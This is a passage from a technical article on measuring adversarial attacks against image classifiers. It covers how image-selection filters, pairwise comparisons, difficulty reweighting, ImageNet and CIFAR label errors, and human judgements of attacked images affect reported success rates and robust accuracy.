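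Selection can also make a defence look better than it is. With ResUpNet, a defence that tries to clean the image before classification, ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 28% under PGD on the non-robust images and 86% on the selected ones. But with no defence, ResNet-50 scored 99.8% on the selected images under the same attack, so the defence had lowered its accuracy on them. Pestana and colleagues say that some papers have reported near-perfect defences by picking favourable images by hand. A shared correct set is a much less extreme selection, but an evaluator can make the same check by reporting the undefended model's accuracy on the chosen images.

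### Comparing attacks on a fixed set

The shared correct set is still a reasonable choice for comparing attacks. If an evaluator runs two attacks on the same models and images, any bias towards difficult images applies to both. The evaluator also chooses the images before running either attack, so nobody can select images because a favoured attack works on them.

The results of Ozbulak and colleagues support this use. For each of the seven pairs in the table above, the three attacks rank in the same order by average transfer rate in the most clear-cut tenth of the images as in the least clear-cut tenth. But the gaps between the attacks can differ greatly. From ViT-L to AlexNet, MI-FGSM leads PGD by 79 points in the most clear-cut tenth and by 11 points in the least clear-cut. Using a shared set may therefore give the correct ranking but misstate how much better one attack is than another.

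Attacks closer in strength might swap ranks. Maho and colleagues compared DI, an attack designed for transfer, with older white-box attacks that were not, such as DeepFool. DI did better on average and on images that needed large perturbations, but DeepFool did better where a small perturbation was enough. A filter that removes images near decision boundaries would therefore tend to favour DI. Maho and colleagues also found that images difficult for one attack tended to be difficult for the others, which helps explain why the ranking usually holds.

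The ranking of attacks applies to the models in the study and may not carry over to others. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 targets with one set of 5,000 images in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. Two of the attacks, LinBP and SGM, changed order depending on the target. When built on ResNet-50, LinBP fooled VGG-16 more often than SGM did (91.5% to 85.4%), but SGM fooled the small vision transformer ViT-S/16 more often (21.6% to 15.2%). Both comparisons used the same images, so the reversal came from the targets.

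Yu and colleagues required only their seven surrogate models to classify the clean images correctly. The set therefore does not depend on the other eleven targets, and adding another target would not change it. However, any mistakes those eleven make on the clean images count as successful attacks.

Attacks can be compared without a shared set. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a study of attacks that limit the sum of all the pixel changes, runs every attack on a model over all the images that model classifies correctly. This makes the comparison between attacks on one model fair and keeps the difficult images that a shared set would remove, but the success rates cannot be used to rank the models.

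### Pairwise sets

A study that compares many models can still use a separate set of images for each pair. The set for models 1 and 2 would still have 580 images, and their rates would stay at 20% and 25%, however many other models the study added. For a transfer attack, the natural pair is the surrogate and the target. Ozbulak and colleagues define transfer this way, requiring only those two models to classify the clean image correctly, but then apply the stricter seven-model filter. With pairwise sets, an image that AlexNet misclassifies could still have counted in the test of transfer from ViT-B to ViT-L.

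The drawback is that pairwise results may not give a consistent ranking. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are tested on three groups of 100 images. Only A and B are right on the first group, only B and C on the second, and only C and A on the third. In each group, the attack breaks 10 of the first-named model's correct answers and 20 of the second's. Then A looks more robust than B, B more robust than C, and C more robust than A. Yet the attack's conditional success rate is 15% on every model. Pairwise sets are best for questions about two particular models, and anyone using many pairs to rank models should first check for such cycles.

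### Paired tests on individual images

Whichever common set an evaluator chooses, comparing results image by image shows whether a difference is more than chance. Images on which the attack breaks both models, or neither, say nothing about which is more robust. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the rest. If the attack breaks only Model 1 on b images and only Model 2 on c images, the test computes

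z = (c − b) / √(b + c).

If the two models were equally robust, a value above about 2 or below about -2 would occur less than 5% of the time.

For the 580 shared images, c − b is always 145 − 116 = 29, but b + c depends on how much the attack's successes on the two models overlap. If the successes are independent, the attack breaks both models on 29 images, only Model 1 on 87 (b) and only Model 2 on 116 (c). Then z = 29/√203, or about 2.0, which is borderline evidence of a difference. If every image that breaks Model 1 also breaks Model 2, b is 0 and c is 29, so z is about 5.4 and the evidence is very strong. The success rates are 20% and 25% in both cases, so the strength of the evidence can't be judged from the rates alone.

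On the 300 images that all three models get right, the same test would not support the claim that Model 2 had overtaken Model 1. Even with the overlap most favourable to that claim, only three images fool Model 1 but not Model 2, and none do the reverse. If the models were equally robust, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in four.

But the test accounts only for sampling noise. If the test set were fifty times as large, with the same percentages and independent successes, z would be about 2.5 in favour of Model 2 on the three-model set and about 14 in favour of Model 1 on the two-model set. Both results would be statistically significant, but they would rank the models in opposite orders because the two sets contain different kinds of image.

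### Reweighting by difficulty

Another approach keeps each model's own correct set but corrects for differences in the mix of easy and hard images. The evaluator sorts the test set into groups by difficulty, calculates the success rate within each group, and averages the rates using the same weights for every model. The adjusted success rate against model m is Σ w_k q_mk, where w_k is the weight of group k and q_mk is the success rate in that group.

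The PGD results from ViT-L to AlexNet show how much the mix of images can affect the success rate. The rate is 1.7% for the most clear-cut tenth of images, 31.5% for the middle eight tenths and 88.2% for the least clear-cut tenth, which gives a weighted average of 34.2%. A study whose images resembled these three groups in shares of 10%, 60% and 30% would report 45.5%. Reweighting the groups to their original shares would bring the rate back to 34.2%.

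In the three-model example, an evaluator might split the images into two groups: the 580 that Models 1 and 2 both classify correctly and the 340 that only one of them does. Weighting each model's attack success rates by group size gives adjusted rates of 34.8% for Model 1 and 37.9% for Model 2, so Model 1 again looks more robust. But Model 2's rate in the second group is based on only 20 images and could easily be 20 points too high or too low. An error that large would move its adjusted rate by 7 or 8 points, more than the 3.1-point difference between the models.

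Reweighting also assumes that the images a model gets right in a difficult group are typical of that group, but they may well be its easiest members. If a model gets nothing right in a group, there is no attack success rate for that group to reweight.

The measure of difficulty should come from outside the models under comparison. Otherwise the weights will depend on which models are compared, as the shared set does. The measure doesn't have to involve an attack. Pestana and colleagues trained classifiers to tell their selected photographs from the others in advance. A classifier that used only simple measures of texture was right 75% of the time, and image networks were right about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

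A related method compares an attack with a reference attack on the same images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer success rate on a target by the white-box success rate on that target, which adjusts for how robust the target is. But if the white-box attack succeeds on nearly every image, the division changes the result very little, and any bias towards difficult images remains.

Maho and colleagues use distances instead, which don't have that ceiling. Let d_T, d_W and d_B be the average perturbation needed by the transfer attack, by the best white-box attack on the target, and by the best attack that sees only the target's answers. Their score is

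(d_B − d_T) / (d_B − d_W).

The score is 1 if the transfer attack needs no more distance than the white-box attack, 0 if it needs as much as the answer-only attack, and negative if it needs more. If harder images increase all three distances by the same proportion, the score stays the same. The proportions may differ in practice, as the comparison of DI with DeepFool suggests.

### Fixed sets chosen without the models in the study

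An evaluator can keep the choice of images from depending on the list of models by using images that somebody else has chosen. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers of a 2017 contest collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images to the competitors for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. The 1,000 development images became the ImageNet-compatible set that many researchers use, including Wang, Ge and colleagues.

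This set is probably also biased towards easy images, since a classifier had to label each one correctly. But the bias is the same in every study, whichever models are chosen later. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) goes further and attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For ImageNet, it uses the 5,000 images on which RobustBench tests its models. With 18 surrogates and many targets, a shared correct set would have depended on the least accurate model.

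With a fixed set, the models in a study will misclassify some of the clean images, which is the problem the filter was meant to solve. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge altered images, rejects the contest's set partly because attackers would get some successes "for free". It also objects that some pictures have watermarks or look altered before any attack, and that all its images are forced to the same width and height.

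Counting images that a model misclassified before the attack as successes matters only if the evaluator doesn't separate them from the other successes. If a study reports how each model did on the clean images, readers can subtract these errors or use robust accuracy instead.

### Publishing the before-and-after predictions

Most of these choices matter less if researchers publish each model's prediction for each image before and after each attack. Anyone can then calculate conditional rates, pairwise rates, robust accuracies and rates on any shared set, and can run paired tests. Researchers who later add a model can recalculate the earlier results on the new shared set without rerunning the earlier attacks.

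Summary figures can't show which of two models does better on the images both classify correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report clean accuracy, the conditional success rate and accuracy under attack. Any two of these determine the third as long as the attacker leaves initially wrong inputs alone, but readers can't tell from them which images were counted. In the example, the models have clean accuracies of 90% and 60% and conditional success rates of 34.2% and 26.2%. Many different shared sets are compatible with these figures, and either model could do better on the shared set.

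The prediction files would be small. A benchmark with 100 attacks, 13 targets and 1,000 images, roughly the scale of the one by Wang, Ge and colleagues, yields 1.3 million predictions under attack, which take up less than 3 megabytes at two bytes each. The predictions on clean images add only 13,000 more, and they would show how many of the apparent successes against that benchmark's adversarially trained target were on images that the model misclassified even without an attack.

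The evaluator also has to attack images outside the shared set and publish the predictions for them. Ozbulak and colleagues released statistics for all 19,025 images they evaluated, along with a list of the fragile ones. Other researchers can use these to check whether a sample drawn from the 19,025 is unusually easy or hard, but they can't learn what the attacks would have done to the 30,975 images that the filter removed.

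## Wrong and ambiguous labels in the test set

The success rates so far are calculated as if every label in the test set were correct. Most transfer studies take their images from ImageNet, where roughly one label in nine is wrong. Many other images show objects from several classes, but the label names only one.

### How a wrong label enters the success rate

If a picture shows a cat but the test set labels it "dog", the evaluator counts the correct answer "cat" as a clean error and the wrong answer "dog" as correct, even before the attack adds its own errors.

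| Before attack | After attack | Scored against the label "dog" | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | wrong before and after | right before and after |
| cat | dog | attack corrected a mistake | attack broke a correct answer |
| cat | horse | wrong before and after | attack broke a correct answer |
| dog | dog | right before and after | wrong before and after |
| dog | cat | attack succeeded | attack corrected a mistake |
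| dog | horse | attack succeeded | wrong before and after |

An evaluator who keeps only answers initially marked correct drops the first three rows and keeps the last three. The model was wrong from the start in the last three, so the attack had no correct answer to break, and both recorded successes are false. The evaluator also drops the two rows in which the attack broke a correct answer.

If the evaluator counts all images instead, the first row matters most. A model that classified every image correctly, even under attack, would still have an original-label success rate equal to the share of wrong labels.

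A simple formula limits the damage. Let e be the share of counted images with a wrong label, q₀ the success rate on the correctly labelled images and q₁ the rate on the mislabelled ones. The measured rate is

Q = (1 − e)q₀ + e·q₁.

Since q₁ is between 0 and 1, q₀ is between (Q − e)/(1 − e) and Q/(1 − e). If the measured rate is 50% and 6% of the labels are wrong, the rate on correctly labelled images is between 46.8% and 53.2%.

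### How many labels are wrong

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class name and asked people whether the class was present in each picture. People who see only one candidate label may accept a wrong one because it looks plausible. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feather boa labeled "quill".

Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Six models proposed classes for each image, and five people judged each proposal. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the images from scratch and named the new labels ReImageNet. Their seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer notices at once, and could use suggestions from models.

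In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used both sets to count errors in the original labels. Guo counted a label as wrong if the annotators found neither its class nor an equivalent duplicate class. For CIFAR-10, Guo compared each label with the most common answer from about 50 people. The table also includes the lower estimates from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021).

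| Test set | Basis of the count | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ReImageNet | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ReaL | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | Northcutt and colleagues | at least 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | most common human answer | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues | at least 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Northcutt and colleagues | at least 5.9% |

Of the 48,912 images that Guo could compare, ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the label is right for 86%. The label is wrong under both for 3,008 images, only under ReImageNet for 2,402, and only under ReaL for 4,448. Much of the difference comes from images for which ReaL's raters rejected every proposed class, about 6% of the set. ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around any object they noticed, including ones that no model had proposed.

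A further 30% of ImageNet images show several labelled objects, one of which matches the original label. Guo counts these labels as correct. In one of Volkov and colleagues' examples, the label is "computer mouse", but the picture also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If an attack changes the prediction from "computer mouse" to "desk", an evaluator using the original label records a success, even though the picture does show a desk.

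Northcutt and colleagues found fewer errors because they checked fewer images. They used an algorithm to flag 5,440 ImageNet labels that conflicted with a ResNet-50's predictions and paid five people to review each one. Fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label on 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then examined 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true figure is closer to 20%.

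That 20% includes images for which both the original label and another label are right. Without them, the experts' results imply that about 7% of the unflagged images and 28% of the flagged ones have wrong labels, or roughly 9% of the whole set. This is much closer to the 11.1% that Guo calculated from ReImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels matter only for very close comparisons. About 80 of the 10,000 test images have a wrong label. The 11th and 12th models on the RobustBench leaderboard differ by 0.47 points of robust accuracy, or 47 images. Wrong labels could explain this gap only if the two models behaved very differently on the mislabeled images.

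Label errors matter more on ImageNet. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, measured robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. At Guo's rate, about 110 of those images would have a wrong label.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Every model that recognises the object in a mislabelled picture is marked wrong, so Guo expected wrong labels to be concentrated among the images that many classifiers miss. To test this, Guo ran 66 public classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, on the validation set. All 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 of the images. Of the 1,833 of these with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 61% have a wrong label. The share is 69% according to ReaL's labels.

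Another 26% have a correct label but show several objects. Only 11% are hard images in the usual sense, with a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the 66 models classifies correctly.

These results suggest that label errors explain more of the "impossible" images than first reported. Meding and colleagues attributed only a small part of this group, which makes up 14.3% of the validation set, to label errors. Guo's nearest equivalent is the 14.6% of images that at least 40 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and 38% of those have a wrong label. The two groups come from different classifiers, but the higher share of label errors is probably due mostly to relabelling that finds more of them.

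Wrong labels account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model gets better. They account for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of those of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. One minus robust accuracy counts clean errors as attack successes, so a good part of a strong model's supposed failures under this measure may be correct answers.

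### What remains after filtering for correct answers

Keeping only the images where the model's prediction matches the label removes many mislabelled images, because the model often predicts the true class instead of the wrong label. But the filter keeps every mislabelled image for which the model predicts that same wrong label.

Guo doesn't report how many wrong labels remain, but the number can be calculated from the published counts. A standard ResNet-50's prediction differs from the label on 11,518 of the 48,912 images (23.5%), and 27.6% of those, or about 3,180 images, have a wrong label.

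| | Images | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 48,912 | about 5,410 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 disagrees with the label | 11,518 | about 3,180 | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 agrees with the label | 37,394 | about 2,230 | 6.0% |

The rounded figures in Guo's main text (a quarter of images missed, 28% of those mislabelled) would put the rate of label errors among the "correct" answers at about 5.5%. With either set of figures, keeping only those answers roughly halves the rate of label errors. ResNet-50 repeats the wrong label on about 41% of the mislabelled images, and attacking any of these can only produce a false success or a false sign of robustness.

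Requiring more models to classify each image correctly should remove more label errors, since a mislabeled image then stays only if every model predicts its wrong label. Guo fitted a curve to groups of images that at least a given number of the 66 classifiers misclassify. If the curve also holds for a shared correct set that contains half of ImageNet, about 3% of the labels in that set are wrong. This estimate is rough because the curve is based on only seven groups.

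ReaL is of little help in checking such a set. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 of 50,000 images where all six of their models agreed with it, so any error that all six models repeated is still in the labels.

Models also differ in how often they repeat wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues report that correcting the labels raises the accuracy of EVA-02, a large vision transformer, only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The change is small because gains and losses almost cancel on the 4,150 images whose old label is wrong but which do show some other ImageNet class. EVA-02 predicts a correct class on about 1,400 of these, and the published accuracies imply that it repeats the wrong label on at least 1,370.

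Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on only the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest that larger models learn the labellers' habits, including their errors. But part of the reversal may come from how they found the errors. They corrected a label only if people preferred the alternative suggested by ResNet-50's predictions, which favours networks that resemble ResNet-50.

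### Accepting several labels per image

An evaluator can replace the single label with a set L(x) of all classes that are correct for the clean image, and count an attack as successful only if the attacked prediction falls outside that set. A change from "computer mouse" to "desk" in an image that shows both then no longer counts, nor does a change from "sunglass" to "sunglasses", which are separate ImageNet classes with essentially the same content.

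A model can also gain accuracy on a single-label test set by guessing which of several correct labels the labellers chose. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking at random among the correct classes would match the label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models at the time matched it 71.1% of the time. An attack could score many successes by switching the model's prediction from the labelled class to another correct one.

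The choice of labels affects some models much more than others. With ReImageNet's label sets, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that takes text and images, rises from 72.5% to 77.6% on clean images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet gain at most 1.2 points. Comparing the two kinds of model under attack without these label sets would start from clean error rates that exaggerate the difference between them.

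When an image has a long list of accepted labels, almost any prediction may count as correct. On images with several labels, EVA-02 predicts one of the listed classes 91.1% of the time, but the class of the largest object only 58.8% of the time. A user who cares about the main object would want the stricter rule, which accepts only the largest object's class.

The length of the list also depends on how hard each annotator looks. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to list every visible object, but they dropped this requirement because some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and were easy to miss.

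Volkov and colleagues also offer 38,628 cropped images that each contain exactly one annotated object, so an evaluator can go back to one label per image without choosing arbitrarily among several objects. Models make more errors on the crops even without an attack, because cropping removes some of the surroundings. EVA-02's accuracy falls from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops.

### Human votes

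For small test sets, researchers can ask many people to label every image and keep all the answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, from 2,571 people who each chose among the ten class names. Guo used the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, to count CIFAR-10's wrong labels.

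Peterson and colleagues used the votes to train classifiers and to compare classifiers with people, but an evaluator could also use the votes to score attacks. Suppose 32 people call a picture a cat, 16 a dog and 3 a deer. Under a single label, changing the prediction from "cat" to "dog" counts as the same success as changing it to "truck". An evaluator who uses the votes can instead measure how much human support the prediction loses, which is 31 percentage points for the change to "dog" and 63 for the change to "truck".

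A simpler rule is to accept every class that at least, say, a fifth of the people chose. The evaluator has to pick the threshold and should do so before seeing the attack results.

Votes measure what people can make out in a picture, which may differ from what the camera photographed. For example, half the voters might mistake a distant cat for a dog. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, and people disagree more about blurry pictures.

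The method would also be hard to extend to ImageNet. Fifty votes on each of 50,000 images would take 2.5 million judgements, and few people can tell apart ImageNet's 130 classes of dogs and their relatives.

### Swaps between similar classes

Many successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet change the predicted class to a very similar one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the labels that models gave when fooled. They reused the 19,025 images that seven classifiers all get right, along with PGD and CW attacks from their earlier study, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one model to another.

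In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the target model's five most probable classes for the clean image. Some of those classes resemble the correct one, and others may name a second object in the picture.

To measure similarity more directly, they used the category hierarchy underlying ImageNet's classes. The next table shows how often an attacked image stayed within its own category. The middle column gives the share expected if the wrong label were drawn at random from the other 999 classes.

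| Category of the original image | Classes in category | Expected if random | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 41% | 90.0% |
| Canines | 130 | 13% | 84.6% |
| Birds | 59 | 6% | 71.4% |
| Snakes | 17 | 2% | 53.1% |
| Felines | 13 | 1% | 51.3% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 2% | 44.3% |

In 15.6% of the successful attacks in the study, the model mistook one canine for another. Canine images also yielded more successful transfers than average, about 21 per image compared with 15 overall, presumably because the classes include many similar breeds. The number of canine images in a sample can therefore affect the success rate.

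Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these results plausible misclassifications and question whether they deserve the same weight as misreading a road sign. They probably deserve less in a security claim, but a program that identifies dog breeds has failed if it names the wrong breed, so their weight depends on what the model is for.

An evaluator could count a success only when the label predicted after the attack falls outside the original category. For canines, this rule would remove 45,089 of 53,294 successes. The result depends heavily on how broad the categories are, and no level of the hierarchy is obviously right. Volkov and colleagues tried to use the same hierarchy to group classes for their annotators, but had to revise it substantially by hand because many of its groups made little sense. An evaluator can avoid choosing a single level by reporting the success rate at two or three.

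Labels are also least reliable for similar classes. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If a model predicts "Saharan horned viper" and an attack changes its answer to "sidewinder", the evaluator counts the attack as successful even though the new answer is correct.

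### Agreement among models

Models can relabel a test set far more cheaply than people can, but agreement among several models is good evidence for a label only if they make different mistakes. Volkov and colleagues chose two models whose errors they considered uncorrelated, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which matches images with text. When the two models agreed on a class, it was wrong 4.74% of the time according to ReImageNet's labels. Models with independent errors should rarely pick the same wrong class out of a thousand, so this rate suggests that the two models' errors were correlated.

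Guo tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could find wrong labels, counting a label as wrong if both models rejected it. On random ImageNet images, the models found 47% of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, and 68% of their joint rejections were correct. On images that many classifiers misclassify, these figures rose to 68% and 86%.

The two judges did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. One human annotator marked 14 of its labels as wrong, and the judges together caught only one of these. An evaluator who uses such judges therefore needs to check them against human annotators on the same kind of image.

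Consensus labels are a particular problem when measuring attacks. If the reference models make the same error as the attacked model, that error becomes the "correct" answer, and an attack that moves the prediction to the true class counts as a success. Volkov and colleagues also warn that judging label quality by model agreement could build the biases of current models into the benchmark.

They get the best labels from trained people who can see the models' suggestions. In an earlier case study on difficult images, their annotators reconsidered labels that differed from GPT-4o's. About half the time, the annotators adopted the model's answer at least in part; otherwise they kept their own.

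### Robust accuracy on corrected labels

No published study appears to have recomputed robust accuracy with corrected test labels. *Soften to Defend* (2024) examines the related problem of wrong labels in CIFAR-10's training data and links them to overfitting in adversarially trained models.

Guo recomputed a different kind of robustness on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers find difficult. It is the difference between a model's accuracy on these images and the accuracy predicted from its ordinary ImageNet score. Correcting the labels moved the average for 22 models trained on images together with text from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, the average rose from 12.5 points below the prediction to 8.4 points below. The test involved no adversarial attacks, so it shows only that label errors can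 change a conclusion about robustness.

To correct attack results for wrong labels, an evaluator would have to attack the mislabelled images again using the corrected labels. Rescoring old predictions isn't enough, because AutoAttack skips any image that the model appears to misclassify. This leaves no attacked prediction to rescore when the model correctly disagreed with a wrong label. If the model instead predicted the wrong label, the attack was designed to change a prediction that was already a mistake. The evaluator could keep the existing results for the other 89% of ImageNet.

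Until somebody does this, the counts for ResNet-50 give an idea of how large the correction could be. Suppose a defended model agrees with the labels on exactly the same clean images as ResNet-50. It would repeat a wrong label on 4.6% of all images, so correcting the labels could lower its robust accuracy by at most 4.6 points. It would disagree with a wrong label on another 6.5%, so correcting them could raise its robust accuracy by as much as 6.5 points if it were right on all of those images and no attack could change its answers.

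The actual changes should be much smaller, and they may be similar for similar models. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of their 34 ImageNet models by clean accuracy largely unchanged. Rankings by robust accuracy may be just as stable, but label errors could easily explain a lead of a point or two on ImageNet.

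## Perturbations that change the correct answer

An attack can change an input so much that its original label is no longer correct. The limit on perturbation size should prevent this, but a permitted perturbation sometimes turns a picture of a horse into one that most people would call a dog. If the evaluator keeps the label "horse", a model that sensibly answers "dog" is marked wrong.

Such a picture is an invalid adversarial example, meaning a perturbed input that no longer clearly shows its labeled class. The table compares the three definitions of success for a clean picture of a horse that the model classified correctly.

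| Attacked picture shows | Model answers | Prediction-change success | Original-label success | Error-region success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a horse | dog | yes | yes | yes |
| a dog | dog | yes | yes | no |
| a dog | horse | no | no | yes |

Most studies use the original label, so they count the second row as a model failure and the third as a sign of robustness. Only error-region success scores both rows correctly, and measuring it on photographs requires people to look at the attacked pictures.

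### People judge the images that fooled a model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had people do this for one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They had also fitted curves predicting how robustness grows with model size and training data, and the curves levelled off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. To find out why, they examined the 2,629 test images the model got wrong under AutoAttack.

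Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The team members then classified the clean versions. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44%.

If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this is close to the limit their curves predict. The match may be partly luck, since the predicted limit is for models far better than any yet trained, while the judges saw images made to fool one existing model.

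An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, about 284, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images did not clearly show any class.

Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set leaves 9,273. The model classifies 7,371 of these correctly, for a robust accuracy of 79.49%. The estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

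RobustBench still ranks this model first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as first on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a variant that adds a processing step to the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. The highest published figure that later tests haven't lowered appears to be 74.97%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard.

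### How far the correction can be trusted

The corrected score depends on the rule for validity. The published averages imply that for about 300 of the 727 invalid images, one team member gave the original label, but with low confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues treat such answers as lucky guesses, which is reasonable with ten classes. If those images counted as valid, at most about 424 would remain invalid, and the corrected score would be no higher than 77%.

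The rule also depends on the number of judges. Four judges guessing at random would give two or more correct answers for about 5% of images, whereas fifty would do so for about 97%. A larger panel would need a different rule, such as a required share of the votes. The three human judges were also on the team that trained the model, and they knew they were looking at attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people is a small sample, and have put some of the images in a public quiz to collect more answers.

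Some of the 727 images may have been hard to classify even before the attack. The model misclassifies 632 clean images, which AutoAttack would normally skip. If Bartoldson and colleagues ran it in the usual way, about a quarter of the images described as attacked were unaltered. The team members also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. At least 3 of the 9.5 percentage points of estimated human error would therefore remain without an attack.

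Removing an image because one perturbation invalidated its label is also a problem, since a more careful attack might find another that fools the model while the picture still clearly shows the original class. AutoAttack accepts any permitted perturbation that makes the model's answer differ from the label, even if the picture now shows something else. If perturbations that fool the model and preserve the class exist for all 727 images, robust accuracy against class-preserving perturbations is still 73.71%. If they exist for none, it is at most (7,371 + 727)/10,000, or 80.98%. Only a new attack that checks whether the class is preserved as it searches could narrow this range.

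The corrected score is also hard to use for comparing models, because an image that becomes invalid when AutoAttack attacks one model may stay valid when it attacks another. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping their 727 invalid images from the benchmark. Their own model failed on all of them, so dropping them can only raise its score, whereas another model may lose correct answers.

This could change a ranking. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues classifies 7,497 images correctly under attack, 126 more than the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. If more than 126 of the transformer's correct answers are on the 727 dropped images, it will rank lower on the reduced test set, although it is ahead on the full one. Giving each model its own valid set would avoid this bias, but the models would then be tested on different images, as they are when a study uses model-specific correct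 sets.

Invalid images are probably the biggest problem for the most robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that images from attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than images from attacks on ordinary networks. Faint noise may be enough to change an ordinary network's answer, but an attacker may have to add features that people recognise, such as the outline of another animal, to fool a robust one. The 727 images are therefore a poor guide to how many invalid images an attack on a weaker model would produce.

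### Changes of class that the model ignores

Bartoldson and colleagues inspected only the model's failures. Some of the 7,371 answers counted as successes may also be wrong, because a permitted perturbation could change what a picture shows without changing the model's answer.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for perturbations of MNIST's handwritten digits that change the correct answer but not the model's. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. Neither prediction-change nor original-label success counts them.

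For a given digit, their automated attack searches the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moves the original towards that image within the permitted limit. The attack doesn't use the model under test. One version limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It groups the differences between the two images and tries adding only some of the groups, so a few strokes may turn an 8 into a 3.

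Forty people classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. The limits in the table are fractions of the full range from black to white, so 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) used for CIFAR-10.

| Alteration | Share that changed the label people gave |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, about 26 pixels changed on average in successful cases | 55% |
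| Automated, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Automated, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Made by hand, each pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a model with a mathematical proof of robustness, which guarantees that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move the model's answer away from the test label. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, the model's answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model will keep its answer even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

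Other defended models had the same weakness. On images where the automated attack, limited to 0.3, had changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at the same limit never did. The samples are small, but models trained to withstand larger perturbations generally did worse on these images. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

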